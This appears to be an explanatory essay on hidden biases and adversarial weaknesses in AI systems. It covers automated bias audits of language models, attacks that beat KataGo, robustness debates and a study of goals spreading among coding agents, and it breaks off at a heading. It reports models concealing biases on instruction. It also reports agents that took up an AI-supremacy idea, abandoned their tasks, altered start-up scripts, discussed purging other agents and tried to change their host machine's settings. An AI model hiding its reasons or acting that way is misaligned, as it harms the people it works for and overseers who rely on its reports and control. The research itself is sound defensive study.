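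A model can also hide a factor if told to. In one of their experiments, GPT-3.5 had to agree or disagree with political statements while playing a Democrat or a Republican. It mentioned the role in 18% to 89% of the relevant cases, depending on the role. When it was told to conceal the role, it never mentioned it in the cases that compared these roles with its usual answers, yet the role changed its answers slightly more than before.

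### An automated search

Arcuschin and colleagues built a system that proposes possible biases, tests them and checks whether the model admits to them. They applied it to three tasks: choosing whom to interview for a software job, approving loans, and admitting students to a selective university. The search works as follows:

1. Sort the applications into ten groups of similar ones and pick three from each group.
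2. Show these 30 applications to a language model, OpenAI's o3, and ask which features might influence a decision. It does not see any decisions by the model under test.
3. Have a second model write two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite.
4. Have a third model check that the versions do not differ in some other important way.
5. Give both versions to the model under test, and compare its decisions and its reasoning.

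The fourth step removed 42% of the candidate features. For example, it removed CV length because the longer versions also contained more achievements. It removed university prestige because some versions replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college, so a preference for the Harvard version could have been a preference for the higher degree.

In one of the remaining pairs, a 55-year-old janitor with an income of $156,564 applied for a loan. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the application that described him as Caucasian, calling the income suspiciously high for a janitor and raising the possibility of fraud. It approved the one that described him as African American, calling the same figure a strong income. Neither passage of reasoning gave ethnicity as a factor, and a reader who saw only one of them might have found it sensible.

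A single pair proves little, since a model may give different answers to the same question on different occasions. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore call a feature an unverbalized bias only if it meets two conditions:

- **Influence.** Among the pairs where the decision changes, significantly more change in one direction than in the other.
- **Omission.** The model cites the feature as a reason in at most 30% of those pairs.

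### Testing one candidate

The test for influence is one that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Suppose a model decides 2,500 pairs of loan applications that differ only in whether the applicant belongs to a minority or a majority religion. In 2,145 pairs it makes the same decision both times. In 224 pairs it approves only the minority version, and in 131 it approves only the majority version. The shift in the approval rate is

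(224 − 131) / 2,500 = 0.037

or 3.7 percentage points in favour of minority religions.

To see whether this could be chance, the tester ignores the pairs with matching decisions. If religion made no difference, the other 355 pairs should fall either way equally often, like 355 tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

z = (224 − 131) / √(224 + 131) = 93 / 18.8 ≈ 4.9

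A z of 4.9 means the result is 4.9 standard deviations from an even split. Chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a million tries. The counts are invented, but Arcuschin and colleagues report almost exactly this result for Claude Sonnet 4, with the same shift of 3.7 points.

Testing many features also produces false alarms, as it does with tests for known biases. Arcuschin and colleagues deal with this by dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of features they test. With 100 features, each must pass a threshold of 0.05%, which requires a z of about 3.5. The religion result passes easily. A split of 200 to 155 would have given a z of only 2.4, which would be convincing if religion were the only feature tested, but not if it were one of a hundred. The stricter threshold also makes the search miss some small biases that are real.

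To save money, the search begins with about 200 applications and doubles the number at each stage. It drops features that have almost no chance of reaching the threshold and stops early when the evidence is overwhelming. Checking results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely, so the early stages use a much stricter threshold. This design cut the cost by about a third.

The second condition is that the model cites the feature as a reason in no more than 30% of its chains of thought. If the model cited religion in 44 of the 355 pairs (12%), religion would count as an unverbalized bias. If it cited religion in 120 of them (34%), the search would discard it. The limit allows for mistakes by the language model that reads the reasoning, which agreed with human readers 84% of the time. The exact limit makes little difference, because models usually cite a feature either very rarely or in more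 than half of the cases.

### Old and new biases

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. These were not the strongest models available by the time the study appeared. The search reported 52 unverbalized biases, counting separately the different ways of testing for the same one. The average shift was 3.4 points. The table gives the number of models with each bias and the largest shift in percentage points:

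| Applicants favoured | Hiring | Loans | University admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 models, up to 5.1 | 5 models, up to 2.8 | 3 models, up to 6.0 |
| Ethnic minorities | 5 models, up to 5.1 | 2 models, up to 6.0 | 4 models, up to 5.8 |
| Minority religions | – | 1 model, 3.7 | – |
| Spanish speakers | 1 model, 4.0 | – | – |
| Writers of fluent English | – | 3 models, up to 4.8 | – |
| Writers with a formal tone | – | 2 models, up to 4.4 | – |

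Researchers working by hand with the same CVs had already found the gender and race biases in hiring, so finding them again helps check that the search works. The findings about Spanish, fluent English and formal tone were new, but an experienced recruiter or loan officer could probably have suggested all three.

The gender and race biases were the opposite of familiar human prejudice. In a 2004 American experiment, employers were much more likely to call back applicants with typically White names. A tester who checked only whether models copied this prejudice would have missed the race bias, just as a tester looking only for the human framing effect would have missed the reversed one Kraishan found. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected the models, but they have no direct evidence for this.

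Finding that a feature matters does not show why it matters. QwQ-32B favoured CVs that mentioned fluent Spanish, although the job did not require it. The model might have valued languages in general or treated Spanish as a sign of ethnic background. In a small follow-up on four other models, adding Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect. This favours the second explanation, but each comparison used only 200 pairs, and none would have passed the main study's threshold.

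To test the search, Arcuschin and colleagues told a Gemma model to follow particular biases and hide them. The search found 34 of the 40 biases and always identified their direction correctly. In the other six cases, the language model reading Gemma's reasoning wrongly classified the bias as mentioned. Results also varied across five runs on the same loan task. The search found a gender bias every time but a bias towards ethnic minorities only twice.

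The study cost about $5,000, or roughly $97 per bias, so a builder could afford to repeat the search after every round of training.

### What counts as a bias here

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is an error. In an extra run on an older model, Gemma 2, their search found only one unverbalized bias, a preference for loans that were small relative to the applicant's income, which is a sensible reason to approve a loan. A cognitive bias is a departure from some norm. The search doesn't include a norm, so a person still has to decide which of its findings are mistakes.

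An unverbalized bias can also be well known. People have studied gender bias in hiring for decades, and a model may have it without ever mentioning gender. A bias that nobody has identified may appear openly in thousands of chains of thought that nobody has read, so an auditor looking for unknown biases should not discard a feature just because the model cites it.

Some of the discarded features caused the largest shifts in decisions. In one hiring test, living near the job raised the interview rate by 20 points, but the search dropped it because the reasoning always cited it. In another, better English raised the interview rate by 21.5 points, and the reasoning cited it 79% of the time. A short list of unverbalized biases is therefore not evidence of fair decisions. Grok had no unverbalized biases in university admissions, largely because it discussed applicants' backgrounds openly. It mentioned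 race in 67.5% of its ordinary admissions decisions, sometimes in the applicant's favour, while GPT-4.1 mentioned race in 6%.

This openness also makes chains of thought worth reading. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with a model built from the same pretrained network but without the same training in reasoning. On the loan task, 99 features had a significant effect on QwQ's decisions, and 96 of them appeared regularly in its reasoning. For the other model, the figures were 107 and 104. Each model therefore had three unverbalized biases. In this pair of models, training in reasoning changed which factors went unmentioned but did not reduce their number.

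### Where the candidates come from

The search can test only the features that o3 proposes, and o3 may share the blind spots of the model under test because both learned from text written by people, often much of the same text. If almost every statistician believes that the share of heads after a head should be one half, a language model that learned statistics from them will probably not list that belief as a possible error. Using a model from a different company gives some protection, but not against a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

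The instructions to o3 may narrow the search further because they focus on what might influence a "malicious or biased human". That wording is good for getting suggestions about gender, age or accent, but less likely to reveal errors peculiar to machines, such as sensitivity to where a line breaks or how many digits a number has. Builders can change the instructions or add their own suggestions, and Arcuschin and colleagues recommend asking experts in the field.

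When a bias is triggered by a rare feature, proposing the right candidate is much harder than testing it. The agent described earlier overestimates costs only when a building plan mixes metres and feet, which happens once in 1,000 plans. If the builder picks 30 plans at random to show to o3, there is only a 3% chance that any of them mixes units. But if somebody suggests mixed units, the builder can put them into one version of each of the 2,500 plans, and the error will be obvious.

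The test can also miss a bias whose effects cancel. Suppose a formal tone helps young applicants and harms old ones. If the formal version does better in 200 pairs and worse in 200, z is zero, even though tone has affected hundreds of decisions. To catch this, a builder can give the model the same version twice and count how often its decision changes. If only 100 of 2,500 decisions change when the version is repeated, but 400 change with the tone, then tone is affecting some decisions. The builder can then divide the applicants by traits such as age and income to find out whom a formal tone helps.

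Failing the test also doesn't prove that a feature is harmless. In a separate check, Arcuschin and colleagues tested nine features on all of the hiring applications, using the smaller Gemma 3. The four features that the search had reported as biases shifted decisions by an average of 1.6 points, while the five it had not reported, such as willingness to relocate, shifted them by an average of 2.0.

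### Looking inside the model

The automated search uses only a model's inputs and outputs. An auditor with a copy of the model can also examine its internal activity. Karvonen and Marks did this in 2025 with the CVs that Arcuschin and colleagues later reused. They chose by hand which biases to test and found gender and race effects of 6 to 12 points, compared with 3 to 5 in the automated search. Chain of thought may explain the difference, since Karvonen and Marks found that it reduced these biases. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks also confirmed that a model's internal representations of demographic groups help cause such biases.

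A representation here is a pattern of activity that carries information, such as the applicant's gender. To test whether it affects the decision, an auditor can alter the pattern while leaving the application unchanged. This can separate causes that change together in a pair of applications. In one pair from the automated search, the name "Neil" was changed to "Neila", a female name that is also much rarer. If the model prefers Neila, the pair alone cannot show whether gender or rarity is responsible. An auditor who could alter only the model's representation of gender could tell.

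The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which most companies do not give to outsiders. It can also be hard to know what a pattern represents, as Huang and colleagues found when their classifier detected advice in the prompts instead of bias.

Examining the model's internal activity also requires candidates, since Karvonen and Marks had to decide what to look for. An auditor could try to get candidates from the model itself by collecting pairs of equally good applications that received different decisions, finding the patterns of activity that differ most between them, and then looking for whatever triggers those patterns. The candidates would no longer depend on another language model's suggestions. But somebody would still have to work out what each pattern represents, which could be very hard if people have no word for it.

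## Estimating what the search missed, and why an adversary matters

Builders may miss some biases however carefully they search, but they can still estimate how often the missed ones cause errors. Statisticians have one simple method for a system that has never failed a test and another for a system that has failed many.

### No failures in 10,000 tests

Suppose a builder asks a reasoner 10,000 questions, chosen at random from those its users ask, and it gets every one right. Its failure rate may be zero, or the builder may have been lucky. If the rate is p, the chance of 10,000 correct answers in a row is

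(1 − p)^10,000

If the true failure rate were 0.01%, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 tests would be 37%, so the builder can't rule that rate out. At 0.03%, the chance falls to 5%, so by the usual convention the builder can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than that. This upper limit is about 3/n after n tests without a failure, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

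The rule holds only if the tester recognises a failure. Until the hot-hand analysis was corrected, most statisticians would have marked "one half" as correct for the puzzle about coin flips that follow a head, so they could have recorded 10,000 successes for a reasoner that was wrong every time.

A system with a tiny failure rate can also still have failures that someone could find. The LessWrong essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell which of two nested spheres in a high-dimensional space a point lay on. The network made no errors on 10 million points, so by the rule of three its failure rate was at most 3 in 10 million. But its design was simple enough for them to work out where its boundary between the spheres lay. In most directions the boundary was in the wrong place, so the network would misclassify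 some points.

### Errors of a type seen once

Now suppose testers have recorded 1,000 errors and sorted them by type, and 30 of the errors are of a type that has occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next error will be of a new type:

errors of a type seen once / all errors = 30 / 1,000 = 3%

This is because 30 of the 1,000 errors are each the only one of their type. So for 3% of the errors, someone who had seen the other 999 would not have seen that type before. The next error should have about a 3% chance of being of a new type.

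If the 1,000 errors came from 100,000 answers, 1% of the reasoner's answers contain an error, and about 1% × 3% = 0.03% contain an error of a type nobody has recorded. The estimate doesn't show whether that 0.03% comes from a single unknown bias or from thousands of very rare ones. It also depends on how the testers sort the errors. If they count anchoring on prices and anchoring on dates as separate types, more types will have occurred only once, and the same 1,000 errors will give a higher estimate.

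### Searching instead of sampling

Both estimates assume that future questions will resemble past ones. An adversary picks questions because they make the reasoner fail.

An adversary can find a failure even by searching at random. If the failure rate is 0.03%, the highest rate consistent with the 10,000 clean tests, then 10,000 random tries will produce at least one failure with 95% probability. A program that tries 1,000 phrasings an hour would finish in ten hours. Once the adversary finds a question that reliably produces a failure, they can keep asking it, so the failure rate that matters rises from 0.03% to close to 100%.

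Most adversaries can also learn from their failed attempts. Suppose a model approves a bad loan only if the application combines a particular opening sentence, job title and reason for borrowing, with 15 options for each. One combination in 15³ = 3,375 works, which is again about 0.03%, and random guessing takes 3,375 tries on average. But suppose the model also outputs the probability that the applicant will repay, and each correct choice raises it a little. A fraudster can then find the combination in at most 45 tries by testing the 15 opening sentences, keeping the best, and doing the same for the job title and the reason.

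Someone with a copy of a neural network can search faster still. Builders train a network by calculating how to change its internal numbers to reduce its error. As *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains, an attacker can use almost the same calculation to find how to change each pixel of a picture to increase the error. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered to make the network fail, and people often can't see the alteration.

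In experiments, directed attacks also do much more damage than random ones. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary took away some of the moves open to game-playing programs. In one family of poker games, this did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) concerns language models that must follow a company's rules when they deal with customers. Some defences were consistently better than others against unplanned attacks, but an attacker that knew the rules and planned around them broke even the best defence within four attempts more than 80% of the time.

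### Why unknown biases might matter most

The argument that unknown biases are the main concern has four premises:

1. Builders can test for a known bias, and users can allow for it.
2. Nobody can do either for a bias that nobody has identified.
3. An adversary needs to find only one harmful bias, while the builder has to find them all.
4. Copies of a model share its biases.

The first two premises explain why unknown biases go uncorrected, and the last two explain why even a rare one could do a lot of harm. A trick that works on one copy of a model works on every copy, whereas a fraudster who learns to deceive one loan officer has to start again with the next. If the premises are right, then once builders have dealt with the known biases, most of the remaining danger from systematic error comes from the unknown ones.

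Go programs are a good test of this argument. They play far better than people, and training them to win should tend to remove their weaknesses.

### A program that beats champions and loses to a beginner

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, released in 2019, became the strongest program available to the public. It learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores the moves that could follow. Programmers measure the size of the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program evaluates before each move.

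In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its reply, but it could not read the network's internal numbers. It trained by repeatedly playing fixed versions of KataGo, starting with early, weak ones and moving on to stronger ones.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points under the computer rules used. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

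The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program, and a new adversary found a different flaw. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, which plays well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games against KataGo with 10 million visits, a setting that can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

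For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before it loses the ring. In a game described on the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary began its encirclement on move 74, and KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves at any time before move 189. The adversary otherwise plays terribly and loses to human amateurs.

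To judge whether a group of stones is safe, a Go program has to know how many empty points the group touches. KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that the network may have learned a shortcut for this, in which each stone passes a count along to its neighbours. According to *Go has been un-solved*, such a shortcut would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would do little to replace it with a better method. In a ring of stones, the count presumably comes back to where it started, so the network counts the same points more than once. Wu was over 70% confident that something like this was happening. If he is right, KataGo has a bias much like the ones Tversky and Kahneman described in people, because it relies on a rule of thumb that usually works but fails in a predictable direction.

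Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the flaw. Other programs shared it. The adversary is so weak a player that it should never beat them, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against either.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. *Human games* records that he won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

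### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of the program's practice games to start from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary hardly ever won. But after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against the improved program, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The first was more of this practice on ring positions, in KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The third was a Go program that used a vision transformer. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might have explained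 its trouble with large rings, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly.

Each defence failed against an adversary trained specifically to beat it:

| Defence | Attack | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
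| Nine rounds of training | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploited a new flaw. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot take one back, because the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier position. The other successful attacks all used rings of stones, and a person would hardly notice the differences between them. A beginner can learn to defend against all of these ring attacks from a short explanation, but KataGo had to learn each variant almost separately.

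The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo usually beat every earlier adversary, and more search helped it against new ones. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that raising the December 2023 network from 4,096 to 65,536 visits cut the new ring attack's win rate from 65% to 27%. But even the 4% in the table would be too high where one failure is a disaster. An adversary with a 4% chance of winning each game has a 95% chance of winning at least once in 74 games.

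KataGo's training has continued since then. The project's log lists a very strong new network in April 2026, with no mention of rings. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone advantage. He said afterwards that he wasn't confident he could do it consistently. Before the match he had said that people cannot beat AI in an even game (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). So the best player in the world needed two extra stones to win by ordinary means, while Pelrine, using the ring trick, could beat an older version even after giving it nine.

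A month later the champion Ke Jie claimed in a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by deliberately playing nonsense, even after giving them nine stones. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) that he credited researchers who had first set a very weak program against a strong one. He was probably describing the ring attack. His remark is not a test of the 2026 networks, and a trick that works on one version may need changes to work on the next.

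### Objections to the argument

The Go results support the third and fourth premises quite well. A search using little compute found a serious flaw that years of use had not revealed, and several programs had it. The results support the first premise less well, because the ring flaw has been known since 2022 and a year and a half of training on it did not remove it.

The same is true of language models, which still have several of the biases that psychologists have listed. A fraudster who can raise a model's estimate by mentioning a large number doesn't need to look for an unknown bias. The argument is therefore premature for today's models, because it assumes that builders have already dealt with the known biases. But people can allow for a known bias without removing it. Anyone analysing a game with KataGo today can check rings by hand, which nobody would have thought of doing in 2021.

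A second objection is that an unknown bias may do very little harm if nobody exploits it. KataGo's users don't seem to have suffered from the ring flaw before 2022. The cost-estimating agent described earlier was almost harmless until a contractor started mixing metres and feet in every plan. So how much an unknown bias matters depends largely on whether anyone would gain by searching for it.

A search can also exploit a bias without anyone intending it to. Suppose an engineer asks a reasoner to rate a million bridge designs and builds the one with the highest rating. If the reasoner greatly overrates 0.03% of the designs, the engineer will probably build one of those 300. The same thing can happen when builders train one AI system on another's ratings, because training rewards the first system for producing whatever the second overrates. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning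 Systems* (2023), published by the research organisation FAR AI, describes the risk of this as high for the usual methods of training on ratings.

The most hopeful objection is that a capable system could search itself for flaws before anyone else does. Its builders can start the search before release and run it for as long as they like, with full access to the system's internal numbers. In a sense KataGo had already done this by playing millions of games against itself. But a player that treats rings as safe will rarely attack one, so neither side punished the other's mistake. The transformer had also learned by self-play and had the same flaw, which is why Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play allowed the flaw to survive.

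An adversary trained for the purpose doesn't have this problem, and builders can train one as easily as an attacker can. The nine rounds of training were an attempt to do this. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so faster ways of finding attacks would help the defence a lot.

Even a good search can miss enough flaws for an attacker to find one. Suppose a system has 100 harmful flaws and its builders have a 95% chance of finding each one. They will miss about five. An attacker with a 20% chance of finding each of those five will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the builders find 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker's chance falls to 20%. So searching first is well worth doing, but to be safe the builders have to be much better at it than the attacker.

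### Do more capable systems become harder to fool?

Many AI safety researchers had assumed that systems would become robust, meaning hard to exploit, as they became more capable. FAR AI's essay questions this and asks whether even superintelligent systems can become robust. It counts the problem as solved if nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This is a low bar. A system would pass even if people could always trick it into giving them 10% more in a trade. The essay gives these subjective probabilities, with "transformative AI" meaning roughly AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution:

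| Robustness is solved | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

These are personal estimates from March 2023, before Tseng and colleagues had tested their defences. The essay suggests that if the answer is "never", AI systems might constantly exploit each other, deter each other by threatening retaliation, or agree to modify themselves so that they can't exploit each other.

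The evidence is mixed on whether more capable systems are harder to exploit. First training image classifiers on a broad range of other data makes them more robust, and so does letting Go programs search longer. The Go program KataGo is known to be bad at careful counting, so perhaps today's systems are easy to exploit because they are less competent than they look. However, image classifiers were still vulnerable after nearly ten years of research, and defending them often makes them worse at their ordinary work. One leading defence reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures of celebrities' faces from 99.4% to 94%. KataGo is the clearest counterexample to the idea that ability is enough to make a system robust, since it played Go far better than any person but had a weakness that a beginner could understand.

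Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about this in 2018, in an exchange that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by the usual methods to keep "squiggles", inputs that look ordinary but make the system fail, and thought no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano's best guess was that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly. With enough of both, he expected training on adversarial examples to work.

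The essay leans tentatively towards Christiano because of an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They trained image classifiers to resist small alterations, then searched for somewhat larger ones that still changed the classifiers' answers. When people saw the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, their answers tended to change too. The alterations were fairly small, at most 30 on a scale where two ordinary pictures differ by about 130. Random alterations of the same size had no effect on people. The alterations that fooled the classifiers were therefore no longer meaningless to people, which suggests that training had brought the classifiers closer to human vision.

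It's not obvious how to reconcile this with the failures in Go. One difference is that Gaziv and colleagues could specify in advance which attacks to defend against, which were all changes to a picture below a certain size, and could assume that changes that small don't alter the right answer. Go has no equivalent, because one extra stone can decide whether a group lives, and two rings that look nearly identical to a person may be very different to KataGo. Arguments are more like Go, since adding the word "not" can reverse a conclusion.

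Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, raised a similar doubt in a comment on the essay. Training on adversarial examples requires a description of what the attacker may do and the right answer to each example. Dai saw no way to provide that description when the attacker is a superintelligence that could do almost anything. People would have to supply the right answers, which is slow and expensive, and adversarial examples may fool them too. A reasoner trained to agree with them would then learn their mistakes as correct answers.

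## How ideas can harm an AI system's judgment

An image classifier can be fooled by an altered picture that contains no claim or argument. A reasoner that works in language also meets claims, arguments and goals, which can harm it in three ways. A wrong argument can persuade the reasoner. A goal can lead whoever adopts it to pass it on, as a chain letter does. Text can also shift the reasoner's behaviour without stating anything relevant to that behaviour.

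### Arguments that persuade although they are wrong

In 2018 Wei Dai argued that human values probably fail in much the same way as image classifiers. A classifier does well on pictures like those it learned from but can go badly wrong on others. People learned their values in familiar situations, so their value judgments in very strange ones may be little better than random.

An AI system could cause such failures while trying to help. Suppose a man asks it to find the hobby he would like most, and it searches a million options for the one he rates highest. It will tend to find something he overrates, perhaps a game he can't stop playing. Dai also worried that people would ask AI systems to write moral arguments and get ones that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

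The comparison led him to suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, and badly outside it. He had previously thought of people as having something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases.

People who replied to Dai mostly accepted that some inputs make people behave badly, but they disagreed about how far the comparison goes. One pointed out that people can reason slowly and explicitly, which should help them notice when their intuitions mislead them. Explicit reasoning has also worked in places very unlike those where humans evolved, whereas a classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to one it classifies correctly.

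Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other. But he said that both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards a conclusion he already wants, and that a person can be so confident in one that he disregards the other. He suggested that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults were cases of people exploiting this weakness in others, and he doubted that this check would work against a more powerful attacker. A commenter on a related post thought gut feelings were safer than reasoning, and argued that a man whose grand theory of society implies he should kill a whole class of people should trust his feeling that this is wrong.

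A more philosophical objection was that values cannot be mistaken, because there is nothing to compare them with. If a woman ranks one bizarre outcome above another, that is simply what she values. Dai answered that some values are more arbitrary than others. A preference caused by a cosmic ray hitting her brain has less authority than one she can justify after long reflection. He also came to think that people apply their values to a mental model of the world, and that in a strange enough situation the model fails before the values do. On that view, many of these failures are ordinary errors of judgment. For example, a donor to a useless charity may be right to value helping people and wrong only about whether the charity helps them.

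Another reply argued that the problem is hopeless if nobody can ever identify the cases where values fail, and that people who can identify them were never really vulnerable. But people may identify a mistake only after it has harmed them. Years after giving a cult their savings, for example, former members may understand exactly how it misled them.

Dai's argument is about people, but he borrowed it from machine learning, and it applies at least as well to language models. A model's quick answer and its chain of thought come from the same network, so they may share errors more often than a person's intuition and reasoning do.

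People know that bad arguments can persuade, but nobody can list in advance which ones will persuade a particular reasoner.

### Why simple goals are easier to defend

Dai thought that attackers would have the advantage in a contest over values. An AI system that tries to change someone's mind can easily measure its success by whether the target starts doing what the attacker wants, so it can improve by trial and error. A system that protects the target has to tell manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how to define that difference well enough to train on it.

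The difficulty of defending a system also depends on its values. Suppose one system has the single fixed goal of making as much steel as possible, while another tries to do what is right but is unsure what that is. The first system loses nothing by blocking every message about what its goal should be. If the second did the same, it would miss moral arguments that it needs to consider. Dai concluded that agents with complex, uncertain values are at a substantial disadvantage here.

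The steelmaker's advantage applies only to its goal, though. It still needs to know the price of ore and the state of its furnaces, so an opponent can deceive it about facts as easily as they could deceive anyone else.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known example of an idea that supposedly harms its readers is an argument posted in July 2010 by a LessWrong user called Roko. He argued that a powerful and well-meaning future AI would want to exist as early as possible, so it might commit itself to punishing people who knew about the dangers facing humanity but did not give everything they could to reduce them. It would be most likely to target people who had thought about this threat, since only they could respond to it. Reading the argument would therefore put a person in danger, so people named it Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

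Most readers rejected Roko's argument. Once the AI exists, punishing people cannot change what they did earlier, so it would waste resources. Roko had tried to get round this with unusual decision theories. Under one of them, proposed by Yudkowsky, two agents that can predict each other accurately may keep a bargain even when separated in time. But the human would need detailed knowledge of how the future AI reasons, and nobody has that. The AI would also do better if people believed the threat but it never carried the threat out. Finally, nobody has a reason to threaten an agent known to ignore all blackmail.

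A few readers were distressed anyway. Roko mentioned one person who had terrible nightmares. It is hard for readers to calm down by thinking the argument through, because examining it closely is dangerous if the argument is right. The threatened harm is also so great that even a tiny chance of it can seem worth worrying about.

Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, probably made matters worse by angrily deleting the post and banning the topic for several years. Many outsiders took this as a sign that he believed the argument. He later explained that he never had, but he was afraid that some variant might work and saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it. The ban drew attention to the argument and kept the objections off the site where people would have looked for them.

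People have long used threats that nobody can check, and an artificial reasoner could also be vulnerable to them. If it multiplied a tiny probability by an enormous harm and acted on the result, anyone could control it by inventing a large enough harm.

### Ideas that spread among coding agents

A chain letter tells its readers to copy it and often promises bad luck to those who don't. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar among AI agents, meaning language models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads agents that adopt it to pass it on. It may also change their behaviour in other ways. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic and the other two belong to its fellows programme, and the tests included Anthropic's Claude models. They have published their code, so outsiders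 can check the tests.

One experiment placed six agents in a software project. Five took tasks from a queue, wrote code in a shared workspace, exchanged messages and kept notes. The sixth, the carrier, had the mind virus in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else, and could only send messages. Each agent had 30 turns. In one layout, the carrier could message all five other agents. In a harder layout, it could message only one, which could message the rest.

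At the end, the researchers warned the five agents that they were about to lose their memory of the session and gave them one more turn to write down what mattered. Another language model then scored each agent's notes from 0 to 3. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted an agent as infected only if it scored 3, which meant that the notes clearly advocated the idea. This threshold excludes agents that only mentioned the idea, but it can miss an agent that took up the idea and wrote nothing down.

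They tested four ideologies. Two were mostly harmless: concern for the welfare of AI systems, and concern for whales. Two were harmful: the belief that AI systems should dominate humans, and the belief that one country should dominate the world, with separate versions for China, America and Germany. For two of these ideas they compared six models, using the layout in which the carrier could reach everyone:

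| Model | AI supremacy | AI welfare |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | spread | no notes written |
| Qwen 3.5 32B | spread | spread |
| Gemini 3 Flash | spread | spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | did not spread | spread |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | did not spread | spread |
| GPT-5.4 | did not spread | spread |

Harmless ideas generally spread more easily than harmful ones. In the harder layout, both kinds spread poorly because the idea usually stopped at the one agent the carrier could reach.

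A harmless idea can still distract AI agents from their task. In one run, Claude Haiku agents whose employer had asked for a software toolkit began discussing whale culture, wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact marine biologists, although they had no email.

The harmful ideas had worse effects. Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy abandoned their tasks, filled shared files with slogans and altered start-up scripts so the slogans would persist. They also discussed converting or "purging" agents that had not joined, and even agents that had joined late did this. Seriously harmful actions were rare, but in one run out of 20, an agent tried to use a network command to change the settings of the cloud machine it was running on.

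The comparison between models is slightly uneven. The researchers refined the harmful ideas against Gemini 3 Flash, so it is unsurprising that the ideas worked on Gemini. But they used Gemini only because every attempt to refine the ideas against Claude Haiku had failed. Outsiders would have to try refining them against GPT-5.4 before concluding much from its result.

### Chains of brief encounters

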